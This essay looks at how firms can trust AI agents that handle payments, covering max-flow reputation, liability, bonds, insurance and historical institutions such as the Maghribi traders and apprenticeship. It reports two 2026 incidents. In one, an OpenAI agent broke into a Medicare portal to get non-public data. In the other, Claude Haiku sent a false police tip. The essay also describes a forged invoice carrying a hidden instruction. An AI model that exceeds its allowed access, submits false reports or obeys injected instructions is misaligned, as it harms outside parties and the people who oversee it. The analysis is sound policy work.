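The solution is to calculate the score from the point of view of whoever is asking. Suppose the firm would trust its accountant with up to $5,000, and the accountant would trust the operator with up to $2,000. The operator's score for this firm is $2,000, the most trust that can flow from the firm to the operator. Praise from a thousand false identities would not raise that score, because nobody the firm trusts has any trust in them. This method is called max-flow. According to Loiseau's slides, no participant can raise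 its own score in it by adding false identities, though it might still overtake a rival in the ranking. PathRank, which ranks participants by their shortest chain of trust from a chosen starting point, prevents that as well. *Trust Is in the Eye of the Beholder* (DeFigueiredo, Barr and Wu, 2008) concludes more generally that untrustworthy parties can exploit any score on which everyone has to agree, whereas personal scores can be safe.

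In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this approach on 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million. They rated each provider by the chains of payments connecting it to providers the buyer already used. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20 per cent of what those buyers spent, and was about 23 times harder than with a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose. But the payments averaged only about 9 cents. If the firm spent $2,400 a year on agents and the same percentage held, an attacker would need $480 to mislead it, which would still be worthwhile for someone hoping to steal $10,000.

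*AgentValve* (2026) therefore treats the flow of trust as a limit on payments as well as a rating. In the example, the firm would never risk more than $2,000 with the operator, however good the operator's reviews were.

Personal scores, like dues, put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. If neither the firm nor anyone it trusts has dealt with a new operator, the operator's score is zero, the same as that of a cheat with a thousand false names. Good work for other clients will not raise that score until one of them has some connection to the firm.

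## Liability, bonds and insurance: who pays when an agent fails

An operator that can return under a new name within three months risks only about $600 in fees if it steals from the firm. The firm therefore needs some other reason to expect honesty. A court can order whoever caused a loss to pay for it, and the operator can pledge money in advance. Either deters misconduct only if whoever pays the penalty minds paying and can change how the agent behaves.

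### Why penalties do not deter the agent itself

Cheong and colleagues argue that the agent is not such a party. The law of agency assumes that people who act for others are tempted to put their own interests first. An estate agent might steer a client towards the house with the higher commission, and the threat of damages discourages this. An AI agent has no income or liberty to lose. Its behaviour depends on its training, its instructions and the software around it, and a court judgment changes none of these unless a person acts on it.

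One response is to penalise the people who control the agent. If the operator had to repay every wrong payment, it would have a reason to test the agent on forged invoices before selling it. Carmakers pay for faulty brakes on the same principle, which works even though a penalty cannot deter the brakes. Cheong and colleagues broadly agree, since they want liability to fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk, but they doubt whether the law can identify that party.

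Suppose the agent pays $5,000 to a forger who hid an instruction in an invoice. The developer may not have trained the model well enough to resist such tricks. The operator may have deleted a warning from the agent's instructions, or the company that supplies the invoice-reading software may have passed on text that no human would have seen. Without logs, the firm cannot show which was at fault. Cheong and colleagues add that the same mistake could result from careless testing, from knowingly taking a risk, or from a deliberate compromise to avoid a greater harm. An outsider, they say, can hardly tell these apart.

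Divided responsibility also weakens deterrence. If each of the three companies expects a court to blame it one time in three, the loss costs each of them about $1,700 on average. None of them would spend $2,000 on a repair to prevent the loss, even though the repair costs far less than the full loss.

A simpler rule, *respondeat superior*, makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues think it suits AI agents badly. Courts ask whether the employee's conduct was foreseeable and whether it served a private purpose, and they have treated drunkenness as part of the job for seamen but not for truck drivers. AI agents do not get drunk or run private errands, so these tests are of little use to a court. But this may be a reason to simplify the rule rather than abandon it. If an agent has no private purposes, a court could treat everything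 it does as work for its operator.

An earlier version of the argument, *Agents Aren't Agents*, comes close to that position. It concludes that the only plausible arrangement under agency law is for the agent's provider to take full responsibility for what the agent does. It also notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability or keep customers out of court. If the invoice agent's operator capped its liability at three months' fees, the firm could recover $600 of its $5,000.

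Cheong and colleagues suggest several ways to make claims easier to win. One is strict liability for certain kinds of harm, which means the company pays whether or not it was careless. Another is to shift the burden of proof, so that a company holding the relevant evidence has to show it was not at fault. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive combines strict liability for defects with presumptions that help claimants who lack information. Under rules like these, an operator could no longer benefit from having kept no logs.

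### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents show what happened when the responsible company was easy to identify. In both, the developer was running its own agent.

The first involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending while running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where government staff found the message about a day and a half later. The company reported no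 evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

The prime minister announced the breach on 24 September and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks.

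Prosecuting OpenAI would have been difficult, as the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). One relevant offence, unauthorised access to restricted data, requires intention or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality, so in law it can have neither. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had one or the other, which is very hard if nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did.

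In November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator and for changes to the criminal law. One option is an offence of failure to prevent harm. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would be guilty if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the company had not taken enough care, and would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, the prime minister did not answer directly.

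In the second, smaller incident, in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

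In both cases the company answered for its agent by admitting what had happened, enduring public criticism and changing how it worked. These are real consequences, and Anthropic's suspension directly reduced what its agents could do. But the Australian government learned of the breach only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. If a company is punished mainly for what it confesses, it has a reason to search less thoroughly. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, and recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting with deadlines. The planned regulator could also penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly, which would make staying silent risky too.

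### When the operator cannot pay

OpenAI and Anthropic could pay almost any damages a court was likely to award for incidents like these, but the invoice agent's operator, which opened last spring, may not be able to. Lawyers call a party that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* showed that such a party takes too little care because it ignores the part of any loss that exceeds its assets.

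The operator's 75 clients all use copies of the same agent, so a forger who found a flaw in it could take $375,000 from them at once. Suppose the chance of this is 1 per cent, and a test costing $1,000 would halve it. The test would save the clients $1,875 on average, so it is worth doing.

But an operator with only $20,000 in assets would not pay for the test under strict liability, because the test would reduce its own expected loss by just $100. Raising the damages to $1 million would not change this, since the operator could still pay only $20,000.

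If the operator has $150,000 in assets, its decision to test depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability it is liable for any loss whether or not it tested, so testing saves it $750 on average, too little to justify the test. Under a negligence rule it is liable only if it was careless. Testing then removes its liability altogether, which is worth $1,500, so it runs the test. Strict liability, which Cheong and colleagues favour for some harms, can therefore lead a poorly funded operator to take less care than it would under negligence. But negligence loses this advantage if a court cannot find out whether the operator ran the test, which is the problem strict liability is meant to solve.

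A judgment-proof operator also has little reason to buy insurance, because its premiums would cover losses that its clients would otherwise bear. The law can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer charged a premium equal to the expected loss, cover for this flaw would cost $3,750 without the test and $1,875 with it, so the operator would spend $1,000 on the test to save $1,875 in premiums. This works only if the insurer can check whether the operator ran the test. If every operator paid the same premium, an insured operator would have even less reason to test than it had without insurance, because the insurer would be protecting the operator's $20,000 as well.

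If the developer had to pay when the operator could not, clients could claim from someone with money. The developer might then refuse to supply uninsured operators, or charge them more. That would protect clients but also raise costs for honest newcomers.

### When nobody can find the operator

A firm cannot recover its losses if it does not know whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models and a network-mapping service. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the new set-up has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the connection.

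Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agents themselves, as units with stable goals, so that the law can penalize them directly. They think thick identification is necessary because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. They compare the problem to a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty if Betty doesn't care about her.

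Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. The law requires identifiable human owners, who may be liable if they could reasonably have prevented a harm.
2. The A-corp can own property, make contracts and be sued. It holds the money and computing power that its agents need.
3. It has a secure digital certificate, and an action counts legally as the A-corp's only if it carries that certificate.
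4. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other agents.
5. When the A-corp does harm, it pays damages out of the resources that its agents need for their goals.

The manager then has a reason to share control only with agents that will not waste the A-corp's resources. Managers will make mistakes, but badly run A-corps will lose their money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, the surviving A-corps will behave like single agents with coherent goals and will take care because damages are costly.

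This contradicts the claim that liability cannot deter an AI agent. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that own nothing, whereas an A-corp's agents would lose something they need. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, for instance by moving a job from slow computers to faster ones. An agent that knows a wrong payment will cost $5,000 may well check the bank details again, even if it feels nothing about the money.

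But an agent can respond to a penalty only if the penalty interferes with what it is trying to do. An invoice agent that starts afresh with each invoice may be indifferent to whether its A-corp can afford computing power next month. Selection might eventually remove A-corps run by such agents, but only after they had lost their clients' money. An A-corp with $500 left would also be as judgment-proof as any other company with $500, so clients would still want it to hold a minimum amount of capital. A good record would give an A-corp something to lose, but it would not guarantee that the A-corp still worked the same way, because its managers could replace the model behind it.

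Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), makes a more basic objection. For two thousand years the law has recognised non-human persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but it has always dealt with them through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Rajagopalan therefore considers legal personhood neither necessary nor sufficient for governing AI agents, and thinks the real issue is enforcement. The A-corp partly meets this objection because it must have human owners, but those owners may know very little about what their company does.

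An algorithm may already be able to gain legal personality. LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, credits Shawn Bayern with showing in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm this status by putting it in control of a limited liability company. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to create companies run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026). A firm that deals with such a company should at least find out who owns it and what assets it has.

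### How large a bond would have to be

A bond, which an honest operator eventually gets back, avoids some of these problems because the operator hands over the money before anything goes wrong.

The earlier condition for honesty was *g* ≤ *pL*, where *g* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of being caught and *L* the value of the future income that a caught cheat loses. An operator that also posts a bond *B* still gains *g* by cheating, but loses *L* + *B* if it is caught. Honesty is therefore at least as profitable as cheating when *g* ≤ *p*(*L* + *B*).

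If the newcomer with *L* = $600 could steal $10,000 and had an 80 per cent chance of being caught, *L* + *B* would have to be at least $12,500, so the bond would have to be at least $11,900. The bond is larger than the possible theft because the operator might not be caught.

| Situation | Smallest bond that makes honesty pay |
|---|---|
| Newcomer could steal $10,000, *p* = 0.8 | $11,900 |
| The same, but *p* = 0.5 | $19,400 |
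| Newcomer could steal only $2,500 before someone checks the account, *p* = 0.8 | $2,525 |
| Newcomer could take $1,000 in secret commissions, *p* = 0.05 | $19,400 |
| Established provider with *L* = $19,800 could steal $10,000, *p* = 0.8 | None |

The third row suggests that a lower payment limit and more frequent checks may be cheaper than a large bond. Bonds work poorly against misconduct that is hard to detect, as in the fourth row, where the bond has to be more than nineteen times the gain.

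Bonds are expensive for small operators. If an operator could otherwise earn 1 per cent a month on its money, an $11,900 bond costs it $119 a month out of a $200 fee. It also cannot use the same bond to reassure all its clients, because it could steal from all of them at once. With 75 clients, it could steal $750,000 and would need about $890,000 in bonds to make that unprofitable.

If the firm decided when the operator forfeits the bond and received the whole sum, it could gain $11,900 by inventing a theft. An independent person should therefore judge the claim, and the firm should receive no more than it lost. The terms should cover honest mistakes as well as theft.

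### Bonds, sureties, insurance, escrow and stakes

Companies can arrange for someone to pay in several ways, and each arrangement gives a different party a reason to watch the agent.

| Arrangement | Who provides the money | Who bears the loss in the end | Who has most reason to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bond | The operator, in advance | The operator | The operator |
| Surety | The surety, after a default | The operator, if it can repay the surety | The surety |
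| Liability insurance | The insurer, after a valid claim | The insurer, apart from any excess the operator pays | The insurer |
| Escrow | The client, in advance | Nobody, if the client gets its money back in time | Whoever decides when to release the money |
| Stake | The operator, in advance | The operator, through slashing | Whoever reports or checks misconduct |

A surety would help an honest newcomer that is short of cash. If one charged 3 per cent a year to back the $11,900, the operator would pay about $30 a month instead of tying up the whole sum. The surety would first want to examine the operator's accounts and perhaps its agent, because it would lose money if the operator disappeared. The firm could therefore also learn something about the operator from the surety's willingness to back it, as long as the surety has enough money to honour its promise.

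Insurance compensates the firm for losses that the operator could not repay. But it also means the operator loses less when its agent fails, so the insurer has to restore the operator's incentive to prevent failures by inspecting the agent, varying the premium or leaving part of each loss with the operator. Liability insurance also rarely covers deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, so if the operator itself steals the $10,000, its policy may pay nothing.

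In escrow, a third party holds money until someone confirms that the work is done. ERC-8183, a standard proposed in February 2026 for AI agents that trade on blockchains, builds this into software. The client deposits the payment for a task, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator decides whether the agent is paid or the client gets a refund. This would protect the firm's $200 fee but not the $10,000 that the agent sends to suppliers. To protect the $10,000, the firm would need a different kind of escrow that held each payment to a new bank account for a few days until the supplier confirmed its details by telephone.

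A stake is a bond that software holds, and slashing is its automatic forfeiture. Slashing works best when the software can detect misconduct itself, such as when an agent signs two contradictory statements. Software on a blockchain cannot detect that $5,000 has gone from an ordinary bank account to a forger. Someone would have to report the mistake and someone else would have to verify the report, so the firm would be relying on their honesty as well as on the stake.

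### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

Clients give more work to an operator with a good reputation, so it handles more of their money. Gatta and colleagues model whether this makes the operator more or less likely to steal. In each period, an operator either works honestly or steals money its clients have entrusted to it and starts again with a poor reputation. An honest operator earns a fee *f* on every dollar it handles, while one that steals can take a share *θ* of each dollar. A dollar due next period is worth *β* today.

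The results are clearest when reputations change very slowly. If a provider handles *v* dollars in every period, the fees it earns by staying honest have a present value of *fv*/(1 − *β*), while cheating brings in *θv* at once. Both amounts grow as its reputation improves and *v* rises, but the gain from cheating grows faster when *θ*(1 − *β*) is greater than *f*.

The invoice agent's fee is $200 on payments of $10,000, so *f* = 0.02. Suppose the operator could steal everything it handles (*θ* = 1) and *β* = 0.95 per month. Then *θ*(1 − *β*) is 0.05, well above *f*. Each extra dollar of monthly payments adds $1 to what the operator could steal but only 40 cents to the value of its future fees.

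If the operator has to lock up a stake equal to a share *s* of the volume it handles, a cheat keeps only *θ* − *s* of each dollar. But an honest operator also gives up a return of *a* per period on the locked money, so its net fee falls to *f* − *as*. The next table uses *a* = 0.01.

| Stake as a share of monthly volume | Added gain from theft per extra dollar handled | Added value of honest work per extra dollar handled | Temptation as reputation grows |
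|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0.40 | Rises |
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.30 | Rises |
| 75% | $0.25 | $0.25 | Stays the same |
| 90% | $0.10 | $0.22 | Falls |

At 75 per cent the two effects cancel out, so a better reputation makes the operator less inclined to steal only if the stake is above that level.

The table shows which way temptation moves, but whether theft pays also depends on the cost of starting again. Suppose there is no stake, returning under a new name costs $12,000, and the new name brings in negligible business. An operator that handles $10,000 a month would lose $2,000 by stealing it, while its honest fees are worth $4,000, so it stays honest. At $50,000 a month, theft would bring in $38,000 after the cost of returning, against $20,000 from honest work. Temptation rises with the amount handled, but theft becomes more profitable than honest work only above $20,000 a month.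 A client reassured by an operator's rapid growth could be trusting it just as it passes that point.

A larger stake can also have the opposite of its intended effect, making temptation rise faster with reputation or fall more slowly. This happens when the return on the locked money is more than 1 − *β*, here 5 per cent a month. Within the limits of the model, it never makes an otherwise honest operator cheat. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when a stake costs so much that honest work is no longer profitable.

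Even when everyone is honest, a larger stake reduces the profit on new business, so a provider has less reason to do the careful work that would attract it. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They suggest staking assets that have few other uses or that earn interest while locked.

The formula is only a rough guide for AI agents. Compared with a computer solution of the full model, it was almost exact for reputations that changed by a tenth of a per cent in each period, but less accurate for those that changed faster. It may therefore be less accurate for an agent that builds a reputation quickly by doing thousands of small jobs a day. The model also assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. If the chance of that were only 80 per cent, the stake would have to be larger.

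The firm can check, without any formula, whether the operator's bond has kept pace with the money the operator handles. A bond of $11,900 that was enough when the operator had one client is a much weaker deterrent when it has 75.

### What regulators and insurers require

Since it first regulated self-driving cars in 2012, California has required proof that someone can pay for the harm they cause. Before a manufacturer tests autonomous vehicles on public roads, Section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code requires it to have insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance for $5 million. Self-insurance means the company shows it could pay from its own resources.

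The rule treats the three as equivalent, and they nearly are for an injured pedestrian, since each makes $5 million available. They differ more in how they encourage care. An insurer or surety has its own money at risk, so it has a reason to look closely at the cars, while a self-insured manufacturer bears the whole loss and has to supervise itself. A fixed sum is easier to enforce than one that varies with the risk, but it covers a company with three test cars far more fully than one with a thousand. A similar rule for agents that handle money would work better if the required sum depended on how much they could send.

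Some insurers want to keep AI out of ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, issued optional clauses that let them exclude claims arising from generative AI when they sell general liability cover. The clauses took effect in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management policy. It applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. An operator could therefore have a valid liability policy that pays nothing when its agent makes a mistake.

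Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded that year, combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own standard.

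Insurance like Armilla's suits the risk that an update makes a good agent worse, because the insurer compares the agent with its own earlier performance. It does less for a firm whose agent was careless from the start, since an agent that always paid 2 per cent of forged invoices has not got worse. A firm should check whether a policy covers money sent to the wrong account, whether it excludes AI, and whether the limit applies to each client or to all 75 together before relying on it. If a shared flaw cost every client $5,000 and the policy paid at most $100,000 in total, each would recover about $1,333.

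## How institutions have admitted people with no record

An $11,900 bond would cost the invoice agent's operator more than half of its monthly fee, and a firm that trusts only people its own contacts have dealt with would turn every new operator away. Precautions like these keep out honest newcomers along with cheats. Travelling merchants, young clerks and country shopkeepers once faced the same difficulty, and several institutions let them trade or work before they had a record. In each case, somebody else bore the loss if the newcomer turned out badly.

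### Groups that answered for their members

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders sent goods to agents in distant ports around the Muslim Mediterranean. The agents could have kept the goods or lied about the sale price. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that agents stayed honest mainly because one who cheated a single merchant would lose the business of the others too. If so, a young trader whom the group accepted could get work from merchants who had never dealt with him.

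The evidence comes from letters and other papers that a synagogue in old Cairo kept because they might contain the name of God. One is from Abun ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a fellow trader's money. He complains that a former associate is ashamed to receive his letters. According to Greif, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him as an agent. Abun later cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his business, so a group that punishes people quickly may also ruin an innocent person.

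Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this account. They find no evidence of an exclusive coalition with a definite membership, only a looser network of trusted associates, and they argue that the traders also used the courts to enforce agreements with agents. They think Abun's letter refers to an accusation in court. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered, and that the works his critics cite contain only four legal disputes over agency. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too unrepresentative to show how often traders went to court. Both sides accept that a good name among associates helped keep traders honest, but they disagree about how much it could have achieved without judges. The case is therefore weak evidence that a market could rely on its members' disapproval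 alone.

Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, conclude that communities and courts tend to support different kinds of transaction, and that courts make a community's own sanctions less effective.

A stricter form of group responsibility, which Greif's *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis* calls the community responsibility system, let merchants lend to strangers. If a merchant defaulted abroad and his home town would not cover the loss, the creditor's town could seize the goods of any of his fellow townsmen who were there. A lender therefore did not need to know a borrower's past or expect to meet him again, as long as the lender knew which town he came from. In 1238, for example, Beatrice told a court in Florence that the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her money. Pisa refused to pay, and the court granted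 her request for retaliation against the whole city.

Greif's model shows why this worked even on a merchant's last journey. Suppose he borrows £100 at £10 interest and doesn't repay the £110 he owes. Complaining costs the lender £1, checking the complaint costs the lender's court £2, and checking it again costs the merchant's own court £3. His home court fines him £116 to cover the debt and these costs, so he ends up £6 worse off than if he had paid. The home court has a reason to fine him as long as the town's future trade is worth more than the cost of settling the dispute.

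The system was widespread. Of the 44 Florentine commercial treaties that survive from before 1300, 33 mention it, and by 1256 towns with 65 per cent of England's urban population had charters that allowed such seizures. Much of the harm fell on innocent people. Students in Bologna, who had nothing to do with trade, were asking for immunity as early as 1155. When two towns' courts honestly disagreed about a debt, trade between the towns could stop for a time. Greif argues that these stoppages were necessary, because if Pisa had paid every claim, Florentines would have invented debts.

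The system declined as towns grew and it became easier to lie about where one came from. At the English fair of St Ives, creditors argued at length over whether a debtor really belonged to the town whose members they were suing. People who lived just outside a town could also pass as townsmen, borrow money and leave.

An AI agent has no home town, but its operator could join an association whose members answered for one another's debts. The association would need to know who owned each member and be able to fine them, and membership would have to be slow to obtain and worth keeping. An open registry, where anyone can create a new agent in seconds, would have the same problem as St Ives from the first day. The association could cover only some kinds of failure, because it is much easier to check whether someone has repaid a debt than whether they used good judgement. Greif finds no evidence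 that towns answered for people who had wide discretion. An association might therefore pay when an agent sent money to a forger, but refuse when a client merely thought the agent had paid a supplier too early.

### Friends, surety companies and fellow borrowers

A newcomer could also ask one person to answer for him. In Bruges, where foreign merchants rented houses instead of lodging together, landlords were liable for their tenants' contracts. Employers of clerks and cashiers often wanted a surety, and a relative or friend usually signed without payment. In Paterson's terms, the friend both vouched for the clerk and guaranteed the employer against loss. But a friend might sign out of affection or embarrassment, and a single theft by the clerk could ruin the friend. A clerk with no prosperous friends might find no one to sign.

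During the nineteenth century, companies began to replace friends as sureties, or guarantors. The Guarantee Society started selling guarantees of employees' honesty in London in 1840, and the American Surety Company opened in New York in 1884. In 1894, the US Congress allowed federal officials to accept companies as sureties.

Companies could back clerks because they spread the risk. If one clerk in 100 steals £500 in a given year, a friend who backs one clerk will probably lose nothing but may lose £500. A company that backs 1,000 clerks should expect to pay about £5,000 a year, so it can charge each of them £5 plus its costs. Companies had to make enquiries to learn what a friend already knew, and they could turn away anyone whose past they could not check. But a clerk whose history someone would confirm could now pay a small premium instead of needing rich relations.

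An operator could buy a surety's backing in the same way, but spreading the risk works less well when many operators use the same model. If a surety backs 1,000 operators and 300 of them depend on a model that someone learns to fool, it may face 300 claims in one week. The surety would have to charge more or limit how many operators it backs per model.

The surety also needs someone to recover the money from. Sureties for small building firms often ask the owners to promise repayment personally, so that an owner who closes the company still owes the debt. If the owner of the company that operates the invoice agent made a similar promise, stealing $10,000 and coming back under a new name would be much less attractive. The agent cannot make the promise because it has nothing to repay the surety with.

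In joint-liability lending, newcomers with few assets back one another. The Grameen Bank, which grew out of loans the economist Muhammad Yunus began making in Bangladesh in 1976, lent without collateral to poor people in groups of five. If one member stopped paying, the others could lose their chance of another loan, so members had reason to choose reliable partners and to press anyone who fell behind. As neighbours, they also knew things about each other that a bank could not easily find out.

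Joint liability may have mattered less than this suggests. The economists Xavier Giné and Dean Karlan worked with a bank in the Philippines that removed joint liability from randomly chosen existing groups but kept their weekly meetings. Defaults had not risen three years later. In a second experiment, the bank randomly assigned new areas to joint or individual liability. Defaults were again no higher under individual liability, but fewer groups formed. Regular contact, or the wish for another loan, may have been enough to make people repay.

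Small operators could form such groups, but they would lack the borrowers' main advantage of being able to see how their neighbours' businesses are doing, such as whether a shop has been closed all week. Operators would have to open their logs to one another to find out whether a member had switched to a cheaper model, and competitors may be reluctant to do so.

### Records that merchants could consult

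Another solution is to let strangers look up what is known about a newcomer. Milgrom, North and Weingast, in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, use the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from northern and southern Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, to show how judges could support this without any power to use force. In their model:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
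2. A trader who is cheated can complain, but only if he made this enquiry first.
3. If the judge finds against the cheat and he does not pay, the judge records it.
4. Later partners who enquire learn of the unpaid judgment and can cheat him in return without damaging their own records.

The second step gives traders a reason to pay the fee. A trader who didn't pay would have no way to complain, and his partner would know that it was safe to cheat him. These fees cover the cost of the system.

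The arrangement treats newcomers as honest, because a person with no record has no unpaid judgments. For the same reason, it fails if a cheat can pass as a newcomer. Greif doubts that the fairs could have prevented this. There were no photographs, people often forged documents, and a merchant with a bad name could send somebody else to trade for him. A peasant from a nearby village could have come once, borrowed money and never returned. Under rules from 1260, the fairs also excluded a defaulter's compatriots unless the authorities at home made him pay. Milgrom and his co-authors show how a shared record could keep strangers honest, but the fairs seem to have relied on group responsibility.

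Shared records became a business in the United States when Lewis Tappan founded the Mercantile Agency in 1841. The agency sold reports to city wholesalers, who supplied goods on credit to country shopkeepers they had never met. Local correspondents, many of them lawyers, wrote about a shopkeeper's property, habits and family as well as his debts. A young man opening his first shop could therefore have a favourable report before he had ever bought on credit, if his neighbours thought him sober and his father owned a farm.

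The wholesalers paid for the service, but shopkeepers suffered from its mistakes, often without knowing who had written about them. John Beardsley, a shopkeeper in Ohio, sued over a report that cast doubt on his marriage and his credit. A jury awarded $10,000, but the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict. Shopkeepers with no local connections had a different problem, because the correspondent had little to report about them.

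A credit reporter could assess a new operator by finding out who owns it, how much money it has and whether the owners' earlier companies paid their debts. This works if the owners are real people whose pasts can be traced. The reporter could not ask neighbours about the agent's habits, as they could for a person. Someone could test the agent, but the report would describe only the configuration tested.

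### Learning under a master

Apprenticeship let a newcomer do real work under supervision. Under an English law of 1563, many common trades were open only to people who had served an apprenticeship of at least seven years. The apprentice and his family signed an indenture, a contract that bound him to the master for the full term, and the family often paid the master a fee. The master taught him and usually housed and fed him.

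Masters took a risk on apprentices because beginners waste material and take up time. Suppose an apprentice costs his master £8 a year more than his work is worth for three years, then brings in £8 a year more than he costs for the next four. The master gains £8 over the whole term but loses £24 if the apprentice leaves after the third year. A £24 premium from the family would cover that loss, like a bond they forfeit if the apprentice runs away. But a master might take the premium and then drive the apprentice out. In London, the Lord Mayor's Court could cancel an indenture and order the master to return part of the money.

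The historian Patrick Wallis found in 2008 that a high proportion of apprentices in seventeenth-century London left early despite their indentures. He argued that they did enough useful work before leaving that neither side lost much. Wallis and Chris Minns later concluded that premiums in eighteenth-century England partly compensated masters for the risk of early departure. In most trades, families of modest means could afford these premiums.

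The invoice agent's operator could offer something similar. Suppose a clerk at the firm spends six minutes checking each of the month's 40 invoices. At $24.36 an hour, this costs about $97 a month in wages. The operator could take that amount off its $200 fee until the firm felt able to check less. An operator with only a little capital can afford this more easily than an $11,900 bond.

An apprentice also had to be in the workshop in person every day, and his working life was long enough to justify seven years of training. He took his skill with him when he left. Learner drivers and junior doctors still start under supervision, and each remains the same person throughout. An agent may not improve in a year unless its operator improves it, and the operator can replace it the day after supervision ends. An indenture for an agent would therefore have to bind the operator, for instance by requiring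 notice and a new period of checking before any change to the configuration.

### Who pays for the first job

Hiring a newcomer produces information about their ability that other employers can use. Pallais (2013), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, argues that employers therefore hire too few beginners. Suppose a trial of a new invoice agent costs a firm $300 more than the work is worth, and there is a one in four chance that the agent proves excellent and saves its clients $2,000 over the following years. The expected saving is $500, so the trial is worth running overall. But once the result is public, the operator can raise its price and other clients can hire the agent too. If the firm keeps only a fifth of the benefit, its expected share is $100, which is less than the $300 cost, so it will choose an operator with a record instead.

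Pallais tested the effect of a first job on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. She advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs, and 3,767 people asking for $3 an hour or less applied. She hired 952 of them at random and gave them public ratings. Half were eligible for a detailed comment on how fast, accurate and punctual they were and how well they followed instructions. An ethics committee allowed these comments only for workers who scored at least four out of five. The other half got at most a single polite sentence.

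Among applicants who had never had a job on the site, 12 per cent of those she did not hire found work there in the next two months. Being hired and then given the polite sentence raised this to 30 per cent and average earnings from about $10 to $27. The detailed comments added little for these beginners but helped workers who already had some experience, who earned an average of $187 with the detailed comments and $101 with the polite sentence.

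The benefit seems to have come from the information employers received about the workers. While employers could see only that Pallais had hired someone, that person was no more likely to get other jobs. That changed in the week after the ratings became public. Among workers with high scores, those whose comments disclosed a missed deadline earned $35 less over two months than similar workers whose lateness stayed private.

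With the help of research grants, Pallais spent an average of $16.64 on each person she hired, about $15,800 in total, and got no usable work in return. She estimates that the extra employment over the next six months brought workers about $52,000 in earnings and employers only about $2,800 in profit. The benefits to the market as a whole exceeded the costs, even after allowing for the value of everyone's time. These market-wide estimates are less certain than the effects on individual workers, because they come from comparing job categories that the experiment affected more with those it affected less. But they fit her explanation, since an employer who had paid for the trials would have received very little of the gain.

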